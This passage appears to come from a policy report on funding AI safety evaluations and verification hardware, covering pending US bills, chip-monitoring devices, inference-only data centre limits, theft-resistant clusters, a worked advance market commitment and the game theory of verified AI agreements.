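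Even with better access, evaluators may be unable to publish their evidence. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could publish its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but a donor who pays for published findings would find it hard to tell what it had bought.

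Laws would create steadier demand. Three bills before the US Congress would set up a regulator with the power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None has passed, and they would create different markets:

- The MONITOR Act would do most for private evaluators. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and the system would rely on independent verification organisations.
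- The FRONTIER Act also relies on such organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version in July 2026 included independent audits, with requirements that depended on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The government might buy testing tools, but it would do much of the work that private auditors hope to sell.

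Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, during which the length of tasks AI can complete would double five times at the current rate. A donor could pay for evaluations in the meantime, so that trained evaluators and tested methods exist when a law takes effect. If Congress passes nothing, the donor will have to keep paying or the evaluators will lose their main source of income. Frontier's rule on long-term demand would probably exclude most audit companies today.

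Customers may provide some of that demand without a law. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, expects governments and businesses to care more about safety than consumers do, because they tend to be more risk-averse. It recommends that governments use their purchases to demand safe AI. But systems that a developer uses only internally have no outside customers, and Apollo thinks some of the worst risks arise from such systems.

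CNAS also favours clearer legal liability and support for AI insurance. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models harm other people through unintended actions. An insurer that had to pay for such harm would have good reason to choose a strict auditor and to ask about internal use as well as released products. Donors who want a market test for audits could add to what insurers pay for them, rather than to what developers pay.

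## Proposals to buy verification hardware and secure data centres

Verification hardware lets outsiders check how a company or government uses its AI chips without seeing the models or data on them. Delaney thinks it is probably the most promising target for AI safety prizes, because engineers can describe what they need in great technical detail. Delaney also proposes an advance market commitment for devices that limit data centres to inference. Others want to fund computing clusters that protect AI models from theft.

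### Checking what a chip is doing

The most versatile design adds a small second processor to each AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a processor that monitors the chip's work and checks it against agreed rules. If somebody tampers with the hardware, a sealed enclosure either shows the tampering or disables the chip. The processor could, for example, count the calculations in a training run and report only whether the total stayed below a limit. The parties to an agreement could update the rules, so a buyer wouldn't have to know today what a law in 2030 will require.

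Building this processor into new chips would be the most secure option, but also the slowest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI. If manufacturers started today, the changeover would finish between 2030 and 2034. A retrofit for existing chips would be quicker, though an attacker could disconnect it more easily.

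Simpler devices check only one thing, such as a chip's location. Servers in known places send the chip a signal and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look nearer without copying its secret key to another machine.

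A sensor on an AI chip's power supply can reveal what kind of work the chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current during idle time, training and inference, then fitted a statistical model to the permitted work alone. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. But if the owner secretly trains a model while inspectors record the permitted work, the method can miss later training without any sign of a fault. The method also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 sensors would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

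Inspectors can also rerun some of a data centre's calculations. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a scheme in which network taps record the traffic of the data centre's computers. The owner keeps the records but gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, which prevents later changes. Inspectors then choose records at random, and a secure computer repeats the calculations behind them to see whether the results match. If inspectors check 1% of the records, an owner who falsifies 460 of them has only about a 1% chance of escaping detection.

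### Limiting a data centre to running models

Thousands of chips have to exchange large amounts of data to train a frontier model, while a much smaller group can answer users' questions. A retrofit that slows the connections between groups of chips can therefore hinder training but still let each group serve users. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that groups of around a hundred chips could be small enough to prevent large training runs. Inspectors would not need to see the owner's code or models, but they would have to make random visits and use cameras to check that nobody had replaced the slow cables.

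Suppose each group can send 10 megabytes a second, and a training update for a large model is one terabyte. Sending one update would then take about 28 hours. If the chips calculate each update in ten seconds, training becomes about 10,000 times slower.

A determined owner could reduce the delay by compressing updates and sending them less often. With 100-fold compression and one update for every five minutes of computing, the wait falls to 17 minutes and training is only about four times slower. These methods may not work as well with thousands of groups, so a funder should pay experts to find the fastest training method the device allows.

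A device that limits data centres to inference would also be the wrong product for a treaty that allowed some training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against concentrating most technical and political effort on one approach. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder than checking that there is none, but it would allow some AI development to continue.

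### Clusters that resist theft

A secure cluster protects a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere. One protection is to limit how fast data can leave the cluster. Copying a 500-gigabyte model would take about six days at 1 megabyte a second, but more than 18 months at 10 kilobytes a second. The limit has to hold against employees and foreign governments as well as ordinary hackers, and still let the model's answers out.

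These clusters have a clearer customer than most verification devices because developers lose a valuable asset if someone steals a model. Longview Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* noted that AI companies were already hiring hardware security staff. However, a developer may spend less on security than the public would want, because it doesn't bear all the harm a thief could do with a stolen model.

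An AMC that pays per unit suits clusters less well than devices. A funder might buy 100,000 nearly identical devices but only a handful of clusters, each built for a particular site. At a learning rate of 11%, making another 100,000 devices after the first 1,000 would cut the unit cost by 54%, while going from two clusters to eight would cut it by only 21%. For clusters, a funder would do better to sign an offtake agreement with a named builder and pay only after the cluster survives an attack test.

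### Testing against people who want to cheat

| Product | How a funder could test it | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Attackers try to make a chip appear to be in another country | Initial prototype, with security still to prove |
| Power sensor | Attackers hide training among permitted work | Promising results in one small study |
| Network taps and repeated calculations | Attackers try to get unapproved work past random checks | Pilot on one rack of chips |
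| Slow links between groups of chips | Experts train a model as fast as the links allow | Parts exist, but the slowdown at full scale is uncertain |
| Second processor in a sealed enclosure | Attackers try to open it unnoticed or copy its keys | Detailed designs |
| Secure cluster | Attackers try to copy a dummy model | Defence against governments probably needs years of research |

Verification hardware needs more than ordinary product tests, because its owner may try to defeat it. Longview Philanthropy argues that such hardware is most useful against an owner who would cheat but is afraid of getting caught. A government that doesn't mind being caught can probably defeat any device it holds. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sets a practical standard, under which inspectors must be very likely to catch any cheating large enough to matter.

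Longview Philanthropy proposed paying for attack tests through a dedicated team, a closed contest for vetted experts, or an open contest. A closed contest seems best for a purchase commitment because the attackers need expensive chips and months of access. A failed attack doesn't prove that a device is secure, so the result means little unless the funder reports how much time and money the attackers had.

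Some of this testing has begun. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the start-up Lucid Computing runs test racks where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo is building the pilot with network taps. Both companies hope to supply this technology, so the attackers' independence is important.

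### Grants first, purchases later

The main proposals use different kinds of funding. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, recommends AMCs for technologies with clear technical milestones, such as secure clusters for large training runs. Kraprayoon argues that companies may fail to coordinate on such technology without a clear signal of demand. The memo doesn't specify the price, quantity or test that a contract would need.

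The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, asks for push funding for the kind of processor that Petrie and Aarne describe. It estimates that about $30 million over three years would produce a prototype that works in realistic conditions, after which industry could finish developing it. Longview Philanthropy also chose grants and expected to award between $2 million and $10 million before its call closed in June 2025.

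Grants are the right choice for a distant target like the sealed processor, because nobody can yet specify or price a secure version. The field is also small. A May 2026 meeting on verifying AI development drew just over 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). They need salaries and test chips now, which a payment in 2030 would not provide.

An AMC suits the stage after a prototype has survived serious attacks, when the technology is close to ready and the remaining problem is making many devices at a low price. A funder could pay for several prototypes, use the successful attacks on them to write the specification, and then open the purchase fund to every supplier. Announcing the fund at the start would give hardware companies a reason to take part. Slow links and network taps could be ready for an AMC years before the sealed processor.

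### One complete commitment

None of the figures in this example comes from a published proposal. A philanthropist wants 100,000 retrofit devices that show whether a server is training models. Each device covers a server with eight AI chips, so together they cover 800,000 chips. A working prototype already exists.

| Term | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Fund | $200 million in escrow |
| Subsidy | $2,000 for each device installed and working |
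| Copayment | $1,000 from the data centre's owner |
| Capacity | Target of 50,000 devices a year, with each supplier's share of the fund equal to its share of the target |
| Tail price | At most $1,000 for five years after a supplier's subsidy runs out |
| Performance | Slows the server by no more than 1%, with a limit on false alarms |
| Attack testing | Six months by an independent team with a separate $10 million budget, before the first payment |
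| End date | Unspent money returns to the philanthropist on 31 December 2030 |

Two suppliers each commit to supplying 25,000 devices a year, so each can earn $100 million in subsidies on 50,000 devices. They need to start deliveries by the beginning of 2029 to earn the full amount before the end date.

Suppose each supplier spends $60 million on final engineering and a factory, and an average of $800 to make each device. It receives $3,000 for each subsidised device, a margin of $2,200. If it sells all 50,000, it earns $110 million after production costs, or a $50 million profit after the initial $60 million. Later devices sold at the tail price earn only $200 each after production costs, which is enough to keep the factory running but not to recover the cost of building it.

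The supplier has to sell about 27,300 subsidised devices to recover its $60 million. Suppose it expects to sell all 50,000 if a law requires them, and only 5,000 otherwise. It then expects to break even only if it thinks the law has at least about a 50% chance of passing in time, so a $200 million fund can fail to attract any supplier.

If suppliers put the chance of a law passing at 20%, the philanthropist could promise to buy up to 16,600 unwanted devices from each supplier at the full $3,000. That promise would cost about $50 million per supplier if no law passed, or $40 million on average. A $29 million grant towards each factory would make the investment equally worthwhile without anyone having to make unwanted devices. However, the philanthropist would have to monitor how the supplier spent the grant, which is the usual problem with push funding.

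The fund would also be too small if the philanthropist launched it before a prototype existed. If a supplier had to spend $15 million on research with a one in four chance of success, it would need a profit of $60 million from each success to break even. In the example, only $50 million would be available, even if every device sold.

### How it could go wrong after launch

Lowering the price may not persuade owners to install the device. If a server costs $300,000, the $1,000 copayment adds 0.3% to its price. Even the full $3,000 adds only 1%, which is within the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne guess owners could accept in normal circumstances. A device that slowed the server by 2% would lose the owner $6,000 worth of computing, so the limit on slowdown matters more to the owner than the subsidy. An owner may also refuse because the device could break down or leak secrets.

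A supplier could try to collect the subsidy without any real customers. If it secretly refunds a friendly buyer's $1,000, it still keeps the $2,000 subsidy for a device that cost $800 to make. The contract could make this fraud harder by spreading the payment over two years of verified use.

Honest owners could also put devices on old servers and keep training on new ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests targeting the data centres that train the most powerful models, which would provide much of the benefit with far fewer devices. The philanthropist could pay only when an owner equips a whole data centre. But this would provide no information about data centres without devices. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) includes one estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025, which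 is more than half the number the devices in the example would cover.

Attackers might also find a serious flaw after installation. If the fund held back $500 of each subsidy for a year and somebody found a flaw after 60,000 recent installations, the philanthropist would still have $30 million to make suppliers fix it.

Software could replace some of the hardware before the fund closes. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a specific model produced a given answer. IFP had thought such proofs required far too much computing to be used for AI, but inspectors need proofs for only some answers. Even if a proof takes a million times as much computing as the original work, demanding one for every billionth token would use only 0.1% of a data centre's computing. An owner could expect to falsify roughly a billion tokens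 before failing a check, which may be acceptable for some rules. A specification that left the method open would keep the funder from buying devices that software has made obsolete.

### Does cheap verification replace an agreement?

The five hypothetical developers adopted a safety measure without an agreement once it became cheap enough. Most verification devices are different, because a developer usually gains nothing from proving that it isn't training a dangerous model unless a law, treaty or customer requires it to. Developers might therefore not use such a device even if it were free.

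Some customers do want verification. IFP compares it to the odometer, which let people selling used cars prove a car's mileage. AI customers similarly want to know that they are getting the model they paid for. But software proofs might meet that need, and these customers wouldn't necessarily pay for a device that detects secret training.

Governments are a more likely source of early demand. US officials already restrict chip exports and are increasingly interested in location checks, according to Tavenner. Audited reports on computing use could create another market. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants AI companies to report regularly how much computing they use for research, safety and customers. Ordinary logs would be enough to start, but in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that such logs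 aren't robust enough to verify a slowdown. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong incentives to cheat.

Amodo also reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for jointly slowing AI development. This shows that developers are interested, but they did not offer to buy devices themselves.

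Supporters reply that governments are more likely to require a device if it already works. Suppose two countries would each gain 10 if both kept an agreement to slow down, but a country that kept it while the other secretly continued would lose 20. If each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will cheat, the agreement is worth (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 20) = −2 to each, and neither signs. If a device lowers that chance to 10%, the agreement is worth 7 to each, though neither country gains by installing the device alone.

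The reply is plausible and has some historical support. The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, largely because the two sides couldn't agree on how to inspect them. The Whirlpool refrigerator may similarly have helped with the next efficiency standard. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing specialised hardware. It also says that research now could reduce the cost and security worries of later agreements.

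How soon verification hardware is ready may matter more than its price. David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the tools aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Verification would let them reopen for permitted work, which would make the treaty much easier to accept. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that is also a policy proposal, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. To be useful in such a deal, the devices would have to be developed and tested by companies before then.

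But negotiators may need only a tested design, a pilot and a reliable price. Suppose spending $40 million on these raises the chance of an agreement from 10% to 12%, and spending another $200 million on 100,000 devices raises it to 13%. The first step costs $2 billion per expected extra agreement, and the second costs $20 billion. Nobody has the data to estimate these chances, but a funder should expect the early spending to achieve more per dollar. The large order makes most sense when a legal requirement looks likely and factories would otherwise take too long to supply the devices. After a law passes, data centre owners have to buy the devices anyway, so a philanthropist has less reason to pay for them.

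Cheap devices could make a bad agreement easier to sign. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) reports Tom Davidson's objection that the AI Futures Project's deal would build up "dry tinder", a huge stock of computing that companies could quickly turn to AI research if the deal collapsed. Limiting the number of chips would leave less computing to misuse, and Larsen thinks such a limit would be easier to enforce. Governments would then need to count and locate chips, and a funder who had bought 100,000 inference-only devices would not have met that need.
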